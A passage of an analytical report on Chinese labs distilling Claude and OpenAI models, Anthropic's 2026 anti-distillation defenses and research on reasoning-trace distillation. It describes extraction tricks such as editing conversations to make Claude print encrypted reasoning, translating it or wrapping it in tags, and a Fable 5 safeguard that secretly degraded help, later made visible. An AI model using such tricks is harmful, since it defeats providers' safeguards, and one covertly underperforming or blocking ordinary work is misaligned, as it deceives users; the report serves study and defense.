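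This case comes closest to displacement of any before October. It includes a failed attempt, a change of target and a stated reason, and part of the work went to a competitor. Anthropic did not explain how it learned the employees' reason or how it saw what they were doing elsewhere. The grading is a plausible explanation for how it saw the other work, since Opus would have needed to receive the other model's solutions to judge them.

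But the safeguards that drove Zhipu away were designed to stop hacking and block answers only on that subject, so a lab that wanted ordinary coding data from Fable might never have triggered them. Defenses against distillation would have to affect requests on every subject to drive labs away more widely. The case also involves a single lab, and Anthropic's report covers activity only through August, before OpenAI released Astra.

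### What outsiders can check

Account records are good evidence of volume and coordination because Anthropic can count the requests it receives and see which accounts share payment details and timing.

Linking those accounts to a company is harder, because the proxy services in between carry traffic for several customers. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It therefore can't assign a whole network to the lab that uses it most, and has to separate the customers by the content and metadata of their requests. Outsiders can't repeat that work. For a group of fake dating apps in the same September report, Anthropic published domain names and a network address that other investigators could look up, but it published nothing comparable for the distillation cases.

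Anthropic usually cannot see whether Claude's outputs are used in training either. SenseTime was one exception. It had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs, so Anthropic's records may include the code that fed Claude's outputs to the student model. But SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic's logs would not show those as SenseTime's requests.

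Anthropic's totals also cannot show that Chinese labs targeted Claude more than other providers' models. The advisory covers several American providers, but the published accounts of it give no breakdown by provider that would settle the question.

The accusers have a lot at stake. In the February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It also claimed that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, which a count of requests can't establish. Osmonbekov (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to whether a company like Anthropic can defend its lead, which would matter to investors if it sold shares to the public. Export controls at the time did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, so Anthropic was also asking for government help that it did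 not yet have.

The administration also had a policy to defend. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that it wanted to act against Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that American businesses use. It could do this by distinguishing legitimate distillation from covert distillation, and it used Moonshot as the example. CyberScoop noted that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organizations over the material they trained on.

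These interests are a reason to be cautious about the broader conclusions, especially about how much the Chinese models gained from Claude. They are a weaker reason to doubt the basic counts, because Anthropic had to admit that a company it bars from its service had obtained more than 151 million exchanges in three months, which reflects poorly on its security.

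## What Anthropic changed between February and November 2026

Anthropic first defended against distillation by trying to find and close fraudulent accounts. From June, it also restricted what an account could get out of its newest model, and from the end of August it limited what customers could do with the encrypted record of Claude's reasoning. The dates of these changes narrow down which ones could have pushed Chinese labs toward Astra.

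### February: finding fraudulent accounts

In its February 23 post, Anthropic described several measures alongside its accusations. It used classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic. These are separate models that check requests or answers for a given kind of misuse. It also used what AI News called behavioral fingerprinting, which looks at how accounts behave over time and can reveal coordination that a single prompt would not.

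Anthropic also tightened verification for educational and research accounts. It shared technical indicators with industry partners and the authorities. These are details that another company can look up in its own records, such as a network address that many fraudulent accounts have used.

These measures did not stop the extraction, and Anthropic reported far higher volumes in September than in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic can only count the accounts it recognizes. Bans had limited effect because each one cost a proxy service little more than the price of a replacement account.

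In the February post, Anthropic also said it was developing "Product, API and model-level safeguards" that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for customers. Developers who discussed the post online doubted that this would work. They pointed out that when Claude's separate reasoning step was turned off, the model tended to work through hard tasks in its visible answer, where encryption did not apply. Real users could also sell records of their own sessions, and Anthropic could hardly detect this, because the sessions themselves were ordinary use.

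*Security Deep Dive*, an unofficial analysis of the code behind Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes three defenses that fit the February promise. One inserts misleading tool definitions, another replaces intermediate reasoning with summaries, and the third obscures the output of the developer kit. All three were switched off in the public build, so the analysis shows at most that Anthropic had prepared them, not that it used them against distillers.

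### June: Fable 5 and the fallback to an older model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for several kinds of misuse, including attempts to extract its reasoning. The June version of Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* calls this category "reasoning_extraction", which covers requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the text of its answer.

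When a classifier flagged a request, the API returned an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with the category that triggered it. This could happen before Fable had written anything or partway through an answer. The customer's software could then send the same request to another Claude model. If the customer had named Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, the API retried with that model automatically and returned a single response naming the model that had answered. Anthropic distinguished these blocks from cases in which Claude itself declined a request.

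With the fallback, honest developers whose requests the classifier wrongly flagged still got an answer from a capable model. But distillers got one too, and Opus 4.8 was well worth distilling. Zhipu ran its ten-day operation against that model in the same month. The June classifiers therefore protected Anthropic's newest model more than they protected Claude as a whole.

In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before any output, or count them against the customer's rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. A distiller could therefore try different wordings and pay only for those that got through.

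The November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* guide no longer recommends a fallback model for requests refused as reasoning extraction, and tells developers to change the prompt instead of retrying it.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard aimed at people using it to develop their own frontier language models. The safeguard secretly reduced the quality of Fable's help. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, because if Fable did badly on a machine-learning task, they could not tell whether it lacked the ability or they had triggered a hidden restriction.

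Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued on X that if the aim was to slow down self-improving AI, the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access. On June 10, one day after the launch, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. It kept the restriction, which it said did "not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work" (Fortune, 2026).

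Anthropic's statement to Fortune was about safeguards for "frontier LLM development", a category that the company's developer guide lists as "frontier_llm", separately from reasoning extraction. WinBuzzer (2026) reported the statement as an apology for invisible "anti-distillation safeguards", and said that suspected distillation requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8.

The two classifiers detect different requests, though confusing them is understandable because distilling a competitor is one way to develop a model. A researcher who asks Fable to find a fault in a new model's training code might set off the "frontier_llm" classifier without wanting any of Claude's reasoning, while a distiller who collects thousands of worked mathematics problems might never mention model development. WinBuzzer's version also suggests that Anthropic had been secretly spoiling the answers that distillers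 collected, but the June reversal is not evidence of that.

### August 31: preserved thinking

Anthropic introduced a rule called preserved thinking in response to distillers who edited conversations to make Claude print the contents of its encrypted thinking blocks. A block works only if the conversation before it is sent back unchanged. Anthropic first applied the rule to API accounts created on or after August 31, starting with Fable 5.1, which was on sale by September 3.

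A conversation under the rule goes as follows:

1. The customer's software sends the system prompt (Claude's standing instructions), the list of tools Claude may use and a first message.
2. Claude reasons and answers. The API returns the answer together with an encrypted thinking block.
3. For the next turn, the software sends back everything so far, including the block, and adds a new message at the end.
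4. The API checks that the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before the block are the same as when Claude produced it. Anthropic calls this the prefix check.
5. If they match, Claude reads its earlier reasoning and continues. If anything has changed, the API returns an error and Claude does not answer.

A hypothetical travel agent built on Claude can search for trains, book tickets and take payments. After three turns, the developer's software removes the payment tool. The list of tools comes before every thinking block, so all three blocks fail the check. If the software had instead added a message at the end telling Claude not to take payments, all three would have passed.

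Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error. The response then lists the dropped blocks. This doesn't help a distiller, because Claude never receives those blocks and so can't print them.

The check applies only to what comes before a block, so a distiller can still ask for the reasoning in a message added at the end. Anthropic has to rely on its classifiers to catch that.

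Coverage depends on the model and the age of the account. A separate rule, shown in the last column, limits which accounts can use a block.

| Model | Preserved thinking: accounts created from August 31 | Preserved thinking: older accounts | Block works only in the account that created it or a linked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
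| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic said it started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse there. This also gave established customers more time to adapt. But a distiller with older accounts could keep editing conversations with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 as long as those accounts stayed open. Every ban made this harder, since any replacement account would be new and fall under the rule. Distillers could still have used stolen access keys, which proxy services were already using, to get in through an established customer's account.

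In November, Anthropic closed this gap only for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Older accounts remained exempt on the four earlier models in the table. The rule also covers customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, so distillers could not avoid it by switching platforms.

### Limits on moving reasoning between models and accounts

A distiller could also try to move a thinking block from a strong model to a weaker one with fewer safeguards, and ask the weaker model to reveal the block's contents. Anthropic had restricted such transfers before it introduced preserved thinking.

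The restriction works mostly in one direction. According to Anthropic, every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, but those models can read only one another's. Opus 5 can read their blocks and its own. Fable 5 can read all of these and blocks from the Mythos models of its own generation. The pattern continues in later models, where Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5 but not the reverse.

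If a customer switches to a model that cannot read a block, the API leaves the block out. The customer gets no error and is not charged for the missing text. If the customer switches back, the original model can read the block again, provided the customer's software has kept it. When a classifier stops a request and a fallback model takes over, the fallback model likewise receives the conversation without the original model's reasoning.

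Before the limit on accounts, shown in the last column of the table, a distiller could save conversations from one account and, after Anthropic banned it, open another and continue extracting reasoning from the saved blocks. The API now drops any block that comes from an unrelated account. Accounts within the same parent organization count as related, so a company can still move conversations between departments.

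Anthropic's second reason for the account limit was that a thinking block may contain private information. If someone shares or leaks a transcript, the limit makes it harder for others to recover the reasoning inside.

For a wider group of models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the API can also leave out a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing. This partly protects the two models in the table that lack the full account limit, but it works only once Anthropic has identified the original account. The full limit applies even to accounts Anthropic has never suspected.

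### Two-stage classifiers, charges and bans

By October 12, when Anthropic announced the 90 to 99 percent reduction, it was also using two-stage classifiers, a design it explained in an account of its safeguards against harmful outputs. A small classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes anything it flags to a larger, more accurate one, which makes the decision. The first classifier can flag exchanges too readily, because customers notice a wrong flag only if the second classifier agrees with it.

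Suppose the first classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate requests, and the second clears 98 percent of those. The system then blocks only 0.1 percent of legitimate requests, and the second, more expensive classifier examines only the 5 percent that were flagged. The design was meant to limit computing costs. An earlier classifier that examined both sides of every conversation had cut successful attempts to get around Anthropic's safeguards by more than half, but it raised computing costs by 50 percent.

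These percentages are invented, but Anthropic did give 0.1 percent as the upper limit on the share of legitimate requests that its distillation classifiers wrongly flag. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, also reported that Anthropic considered the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons. That comparison is about how hard the system is to get around, not how often it will interrupt customers' work, which depends on what they ask Claude to do.

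Anthropic also set tighter limits for repeat offenders. On September 24, it began to charge for requests blocked before any output in three categories: biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction. It chose these because it measured few false positives in them, and said the aim was to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Requests blocked as possible cyberattacks stayed free. Blocked requests also began to count against rate limits.

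The charge is unlikely to deter a large lab. One lab sent Claude twelve thousand test requests. If each had contained 1,000 tokens and the classifier had blocked them all, the 12 million tokens would have cost the lab $600 even at Fable's output price of $50 per million, which is higher than its prompt price. Proxy services that pay with stolen cards would not bear the cost. The rate limit may matter more, because each blocked request now counts against it, so an account can do less before Anthropic bans it.

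杨 reported that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation by mid-October. That number alone is weak evidence of how much extraction the bans prevented, because their effect depends just as much on how quickly Anthropic closed each account. Alibaba's campaign in the spring used almost 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges, or about 1,150 per account. If Anthropic had closed each account after a tenth of that activity, they would have produced under three million exchanges.

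### Costs to legitimate developers

Preserved thinking mainly affects companies that build their own software on Claude's API, because such software often edits earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons. The most common edit is probably compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary so that a long conversation fits within the model's limits. Some programs also insert reminders into earlier messages or change the list of tools partway through a task. All of these edits can now cause an error.

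Anthropic responded with replacements for the most common edits. Its own compaction feature summarizes older turns and keeps recent ones word for word, and another feature lets developers change tools during a conversation without changing the earlier text. Both were still in beta. Anthropic also published migration guides and a prompt that has Claude Code search a developer's code for edits that would fail the check.

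Developers who can't adapt immediately can have the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude then loses its earlier reasoning. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap and warns that it can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

Anthropic also pointed out that requests are cheaper and faster when the earlier text stays the same, because the API can reuse work it has already done on that text. Developers could already get this benefit by leaving their conversations unedited, and preserved thinking takes away the choice for those who had a reason to edit.

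Removing sensitive data has also become harder. If a user pastes a password into a conversation and the developer later deletes it, the deletion breaks the reasoning blocks that follow. Anthropic tells developers to remove those blocks too, so Claude has to continue without that reasoning, and its answers for the rest of the task may be worse or more expensive.

People who use Claude Code, Claude Cowork or the Claude.ai website do not have to change anything, because Anthropic's products handle the blocks for them. Other developers have to handle the blocks themselves, and some of them make coding tools that compete with Claude Code.

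#### Blocked requests

The reasoning classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1 percent, but the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. Anthropic lists several ordinary prompt designs that can set off the classifier, including a scratchpad that Claude fills in before it answers, a field called "reasoning" in structured output, and a running log of the model's thoughts. Developers used such designs to get better answers or to check Claude's work. If an application's standing instructions contain one of them, the classifier could repeatedly block its requests while the average rate across all customers stays low.

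It is also unclear whether Anthropic would count these cases as errors. For every other category, its guide warns that benign work can trigger the classifier. The entry for reasoning extraction has no such warning, and the guide treats the problem as the developer's to fix by rewriting the prompt. If Anthropic counts flagging a harmless scratchpad as a correct detection, the published rate leaves out some of the developers who lose an answer.

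Anthropic suggests asking Claude for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of its actions. Developers can also read the summarized reasoning, or contact support if a reworded prompt still fails. They may have to pay for the blocked requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic can block a legitimate request and charge for it even though the model never responds.

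Some earlier complaints about false positives had little to do with distillation. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described Fable's safety filters in general and linked Anthropic's caution to the model's hacking abilities. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic was trying to wrongly flag fewer requests, but did not expect the company to give up its aggressive approach.

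#### Hidden reasoning and resellers

Summaries do not satisfy developers who need a full record. McCanna (2026) reported in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that the files Claude Code had saved on his computer contained a 600-character encrypted signature and no readable text where he expected the model's reasoning. He complained that he could not document why his own agent had acted as it did, and warned other developers not to promise anyone an audit trail. He wrote that customers needed an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning.

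His complaint dates from June 22, so it concerns the encryption Anthropic was already using then. The changes that began in August did not resolve it, and the reasoning classifier blocked one workaround, which was to have Claude write its reasoning into the answer.

A legitimate reseller that offers Claude to many customers through one account could lose access for all of them because one was distilling. On October 20, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a reseller identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban one customer without cutting off the others. A day later, it added a way for resellers to see which of their customers it had restricted or banned.

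User profiles could also help Anthropic with attribution, since proxy services mix the traffic of many customers. But they depend on the reseller's honesty, and a fraudulent proxy service has no reason to identify its customers correctly and could invent them.

### What preceded the October report

Anthropic made most of the changes before The Information's article of October 28. It introduced the account checks in February, Fable's reasoning classifier in June and preserved thinking for new accounts around the start of September. It began charging for blocked requests on September 24, which was 23 days before DeepSeek released its October update and 29 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. All four changes could have affected the supply of Claude data while the two labs were preparing those models.

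Anthropic introduced user profiles on October 20, after DeepSeek's release and only three days before Moonshot's, so they were too late to matter. It extended preserved thinking to all accounts with Fable 5.2 in November, after the article had appeared. That change may have added to the difficulties Reuters reported at Moonshot late that month, but it cannot explain a move to Astra before October 28.

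Fable 5.1, the first model with the preserved thinking rule, was on sale by September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra. The cause of any shift to Astra is therefore especially hard to identify, because the dates fit equally well whether the rule drove distillers away from Claude or the new model attracted them.

A lab's reason to leave Claude also depended on the kind of data it wanted. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) described the new safeguards as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Neither preserved thinking nor the limits on which models and accounts can read a block stops anyone from collecting final answers. A lab that trained mainly on finished code or graded answers still faced account bans, but it had much less reason to leave than a lab that depended on reasoning traces.

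## How much the Claude defenses achieved: Anthropic's figures and training experiments

Anthropic announced on October 12 that the number of reasoning-trace tokens distillers were extracting from Claude had fallen by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters quoted the company as saying the number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure excludes final answers, so it would show a steep fall even if a lab stopped collecting Claude's reasoning but collected as many final answers as before.

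### The size and timing of the fall

A 90 percent cut, the low end of Anthropic's range, would leave a distiller with ten times as much data as a 99 percent cut, the high end. That difference could decide whether it still gets enough to train on. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that two of the labs accused in February, mainly MiniMax, had taken 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. A 90 percent cut from the high end of Lambert's estimate would leave 40 billion tokens, twice what his team used for a fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3. A 99 percent cut from the low end would leave 1.5 billion. Lambert counted all the text in the exchanges, not just the reasoning, so these figures give only a sense of scale.

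Anthropic wrote that it had made the progress "in recent months" and called its evidence early. Neither Radar Digital nor 许 reports which month Anthropic used as the starting point. The choice affects the figure because distillation comes in bursts. DeepSeek's July campaign lasted 14 days, and one of Zhipu's operations lasted only ten. Compared with mid-July, a quiet week in October could look like a steep fall even without new defenses. The release of Astra on September 3 could also have lowered the figure, if distillers left Claude simply because they wanted the newer model.

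Anthropic's other figures suggest that the defenses had a real effect. Radar Digital reported that the company often closed accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, which left little time to collect anything. According to 许, Anthropic also refused trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, giving up meaningful revenue. Anthropic might never have collected the part of that revenue charged to stolen cards. The refused traffic shows that Anthropic blocked a lot of extraction, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic missed.

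### Extraction that Anthropic does not detect

The 90 to 99 percent figure rests on Anthropic's own estimates of the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted on its platform. Radar Digital points out that it is not an independent measurement. Its main weakness is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes:

measured extraction = actual extraction × share detected

A fall in either factor lowers the result. In the invented cases below, distillers at first extract 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, and Anthropic detects 80 billion of them. In each case it later detects 4 billion, a measured fall of 95 percent.

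| Invented case | Actual extraction later | Share detected later | Measured later | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defenses work and detection stays as good | 5 billion | 80% | 4 billion | 95% |
| The defenses work in part and distillers hide better | 40 billion | 10% | 4 billion | 60% |
| Distillers only hide better | 100 billion | 4% | 4 billion | None |

Anthropic's figures could also understate the fall in extraction, because its detection improved during the year. If it had caught 40 percent of the extraction at first and 80 percent later, an actual fall of 95 percent would have looked like 90 percent.

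Distillers had reason to hide better because Anthropic was closing their accounts faster. Proxy traffic helped them hide, as did the older accounts that Anthropic had exempted from preserved thinking.

But preserved thinking and the limits on moving reasoning between models and accounts apply to all customers, not only recognized distillers, so they also reduce undetected extraction. They are the best reason to think that a good part of the fall is real, but they do not support a figure as precise as 90 or 99 percent.

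Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of protections, and that it does not know how long the results will last. It reports that its classifiers have stopped some new tricks, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between particular tags. Alibaba's fixed prompt had used tags similarly. But preserved thinking had been in force for only six weeks when Anthropic published its figure. A patient lab might need longer than that to find a weakness, and would have little reason to reveal one.

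### What Claude's full reasoning was worth to a student

Anthropic also tested how much a distiller gains from full reasoning traces. According to 许, a student model trained on complete traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8 percent. In each of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the model gets a description of a problem in a real software project and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

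The 8.6-point gap amounts to 43 tasks (402 solved versus 359). That is roughly three times the difference that the choice of tasks would typically produce by chance. Chance in the training is harder to rule out, because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different student models, and 许 does not mention any repeated runs.

许's account also leaves out the name of the student, its score before training and the amount of data. The missing starting score makes the gap hard to interpret. Anthropic's result establishes that full traces were better than summaries in this test, but not how much the summaries taught. If the student started at a score of b, the summaries delivered this share of the gain from full traces:

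(71.8 − b) / (80.4 − b)

The answer varies enormously with b, as these hypothetical starting scores show.

| Score before training | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain kept with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 79% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 58% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |
| 75% | 5.4 points | −3.2 points | None; the summaries did harm |

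Hiding the full traces would have removed about a fifth of the benefit of distillation for a weak student and nearly all of it for a strong one. The labs Anthropic accuses already have strong models, so the lower rows may be closer to their situation, but that is a guess.

Full traces are longer than summaries, so a student model trained on the same number of examples gets more text from full traces. Part of the 8.6 points could come from that extra text, in which case a distiller could make up some of the loss by collecting more summaries.

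The online digest Rosa Del Mar (2026) describes tests in SWE-bench Verified that accept a solution only if it contains a particular function name or piece of text, which a model may have no way to know, so a correct repair can fail. This mostly affects both students equally, so it distorts their scores more than the gap between them. But the tasks come from public projects, and if Opus was trained on the original repairs, its full traces might have passed on some of those names while the summaries dropped them. That would make full reasoning look more valuable than it is.

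### Summaries and bare answers in outside experiments

Researchers outside the large labs have found a similar gap for a different kind of task. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained student models to operate websites by imitating a teacher's recorded sessions. On the WebArena benchmark, the student that saw the teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 33.6 percent for a student that saw only the actions.

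Students trained on partial reasoning did even worse. The teacher's passages of reasoning averaged 1,011 characters. Students completed 31.0 percent of the tasks when trained on passages cut off at 500 characters, and 26.8 percent when the limit was 250. The paper suggests that the students learned to stop in the middle of a thought. The result does not carry over directly to the summaries Anthropic shows, because a proper summary does not break off like that.

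Another comparison in the same paper is closer to Claude's case. When the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, the student's score fell to 24.4 percent. They suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking out of sight and wrote only a condensed version in the visible trace. If so, the student did worse because it could learn only from the visible text. This remains a hypothesis, since the larger budget may also have changed the teacher's behavior in other ways.

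*Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) found no clear benefit from more detailed reasoning. It compared detailed traces, minimal traces and two sets of summaries, written by models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The differences were small and followed no clear pattern. The paper suggests that once a student gets some minimum of reasoning, further detail neither helps nor hurts. Summaries may therefore be enough for some skills but not for the agentic ones that the Chinese labs mostly wanted. Repairing software and operating a website take many steps that depend on each other, and a summary can easily omit one that the student needed.

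Training a model on answers without the reasoning behind them can make it less accurate. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that one student model's accuracy fell from 71.2 to 61.0 percent after it was trained on a stronger model's answers. A model that already reasons before it answers may stop doing so if every new example gives only the result.

### Substitute reasoning

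A distiller who has only the teacher's answers can have another model write reasoning that leads to them. Several papers from 2026 found that this reasoning can serve the same purpose in training as the teacher's hidden trace.

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, reconstructed reasoning for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, whose actual reasoning they could not see. Adding the reconstructed reasoning to the answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student model's score by 8.93 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and by 6.40 points on the harder MATH-500, compared with training on the answers alone. They also tested open models, whose real reasoning traces are available, and found that students often did better with the reconstructions than with the real traces.

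The reconstructions were only loosely similar to the originals. Shen and colleagues showed a judge model a real trace and two reconstructions, one made from the same model's answer and one from a different model's answer to the same problem. The judge rated the same-model reconstruction as more similar to the real trace in about 57 to 65 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half, against 50 percent by chance. The benefit to the student therefore did not depend on recovering the teacher's original traces.

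*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* also found that reconstructed traces were nearly as good as real ones for training and better than every other method available to an outsider. According to the paper, this is because the real traces from its teacher model, DeepSeek's R1, often contain dead ends, while a reconstruction goes straight to the answer.

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, ran the test most relevant to Claude, training two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 5,000 answers from Claude Fable 5. One version learned from the answers and the reasoning recorded alongside them, and the other from the same answers with substitute reasoning in Qwen's style. The version trained on substitute reasoning scored higher on two sets of short programming problems, by 68.3 to 64.6 percent on HumanEval+ and by 59.5 to 52.4 percent on MBPP+. The two versions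 scored about the same on three general tests.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, and the difference there was six problems. Wang trained each student model only once, and during that single run the score of the student trained with the recorded reasoning fell from 66.5 to 33.5 percent on HumanEval+, then rose to 64.6. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held all five times Wang measured it. Wang also has a commercial interest, since the paper advertises a data service based on the method.

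It is also unclear whether the substitutes were compared with Fable's full reasoning. Wang describes the recorded reasoning as Fable's real traces, but it came from a public collection of sessions in the coding tool Cursor, and Anthropic normally shows customers only summaries. If the collection contains summaries, Wang showed only that substitutes can beat summarized reasoning, which is a much weaker claim.

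In another of Wang's comparisons, a student trained on both the reasoning and the answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the student's own family, reached only 47.0 percent on HumanEval+ and 24.6 percent on MBPP+. A student trained on Fable's answers with Qwen-style reasoning scored 21 and 35 points higher. Each result again comes from a single run, but the gap is large and suggests that much of what a student gains from Claude comes from the answers, which Anthropic has not hidden.

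Substitutes can also fail badly. Wang applied an earlier reconstruction method to answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, and the student model scored 3.7 percent on HumanEval+, compared with 59.2 percent using Wang's own substitutes for the same answers. Shen and colleagues cite research in which simply telling a model to justify a given answer made the training data worse. DeepSeek's attempt to have Claude explain finished answers may have had the same weakness, so even a large collection of such explanations may not be good training data.

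### Making visible reasoning less useful

Instead of hiding the trace, a lab could show its model's reasoning in a form that people can use but student models learn little from. This would help the developers who complain that they cannot check what Claude did, but all the methods so far have drawbacks.

Antidistillation sampling favors words, at each step of generation, that are still plausible under the teacher model but would make the text less useful for training a student. The lab does not know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a stand-in model to predict the harm. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this adds computation to every answer and can leave odd traces in the text. Paying customers would notice these traces, such as a switch to another language in the middle of an English problem.

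In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model rewrite the teacher's finished traces. The rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, while the teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. The effect was larger on stronger students, perhaps because they were better at learning the faulty reasoning. The same technique can plant a watermark, a hidden association that a student picks up in training and the lab can later test for. The paper reports almost no false alarms from this test.

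A gentler approach rewrites the trace in a way meant to preserve all its information. It removes the model's self-talk and puts intermediate conclusions before the steps that lead to them. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) tested this on student models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using data sets of about 17,000 and 114,000 examples. Ma and colleagues judge that the method preserves meaning better than others but has only a limited effect on distillation.

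These tests may overstate how well the defenses work if the student model trains on every example it receives, because a real distiller can discard bad ones. *The Distillation Game* (2026) therefore used a student that weights its training examples, and this student gave clean traces more weight than faulty ones. A defense that spoils only some of the traces would be less effective against such a student.

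The same paper shows how a student can learn less from a trace even when the trace is correct. In one problem, the ordinary trace first derived the general form of a function, f(x) = k/x. A trace protected by a method called PoE substituted two numbers into the given equation to get f(40) directly. Both traces were valid, but only the ordinary one contained a formula that the student could use for other values.

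Researchers do not yet agree on which parts of a trace a student needs. PoE's traces usually lack the hesitation and backtracking of ordinary ones, yet *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* says its reconstructions are good training material because they lack the same features. Until researchers agree, a lab that publishes altered reasoning cannot be sure it is protecting anything. Hiding the trace is safer for the lab, though worse for its customers.

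### What a distiller loses when only the answers stay open

The best available estimate of the loss on long programming tasks is Anthropic's 8.6 points, which applies to a distiller who can still get summaries. A distiller who has only bare answers may lose more, or even end up with a worse model than before. In tests on mathematics and short programs, adding good substitute reasoning avoided much of this loss, but the student models had only 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether substitutes work as well for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or for tasks that take hundreds of steps.

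The defenses hardly affect some uses of Claude. For reinforcement learning, a lab mainly needs tasks and grades, and Claude provides both in its visible answers. Programs written by Claude are also useful without the reasoning behind them, because the lab can run them and keep the ones that work.

Closing off Claude's reasoning hurts these labs partly by making them use more computing power. Stolen traces are ready to use, but a lab that replaces them has to train a model to write substitutes, generate large numbers of them and discard the bad ones. Even if the substitutes taught a student model just as well, the lab would lose some of the saving that made distillation attractive.

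## OpenAI's records: extraction from its models before and after GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published much less about extraction from its models than Anthropic has about Claude. In February 2026 it sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek, in September it described an extraction campaign from July, and in November it set out its defenses. These disclosures show that people were extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models two months before Astra came out, and that Astra's first safeguards often failed to stop the same kind of extraction in OpenAI's own tests.

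### The February memo on DeepSeek

On February 12, eleven days before Anthropic made its first accusations, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. In it, the company complained that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and its American competitors had built, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek wanted the American models' outputs to train the next generation of its R1 chatbot. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after the first R1 came out in January 2025.

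Besides describing the masked accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, OpenAI wrote in the memo that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect outputs from American models automatically, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper The News. Such code would point to an organized effort, since an engineer who only wanted to try a rival's product would not need it. Neither news report explains how OpenAI knew about the code, which presumably ran on DeepSeek's own computers. OpenAI may have inferred the code's existence from the pattern of the requests. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

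At the time, OpenAI already restricted who could use its models and had measures against misuse of their outputs. It told the committee that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for evading those measures. The two reports do not describe these defenses in detail. They also give no number of accounts or requests to compare with the counts that Anthropic published later that month.

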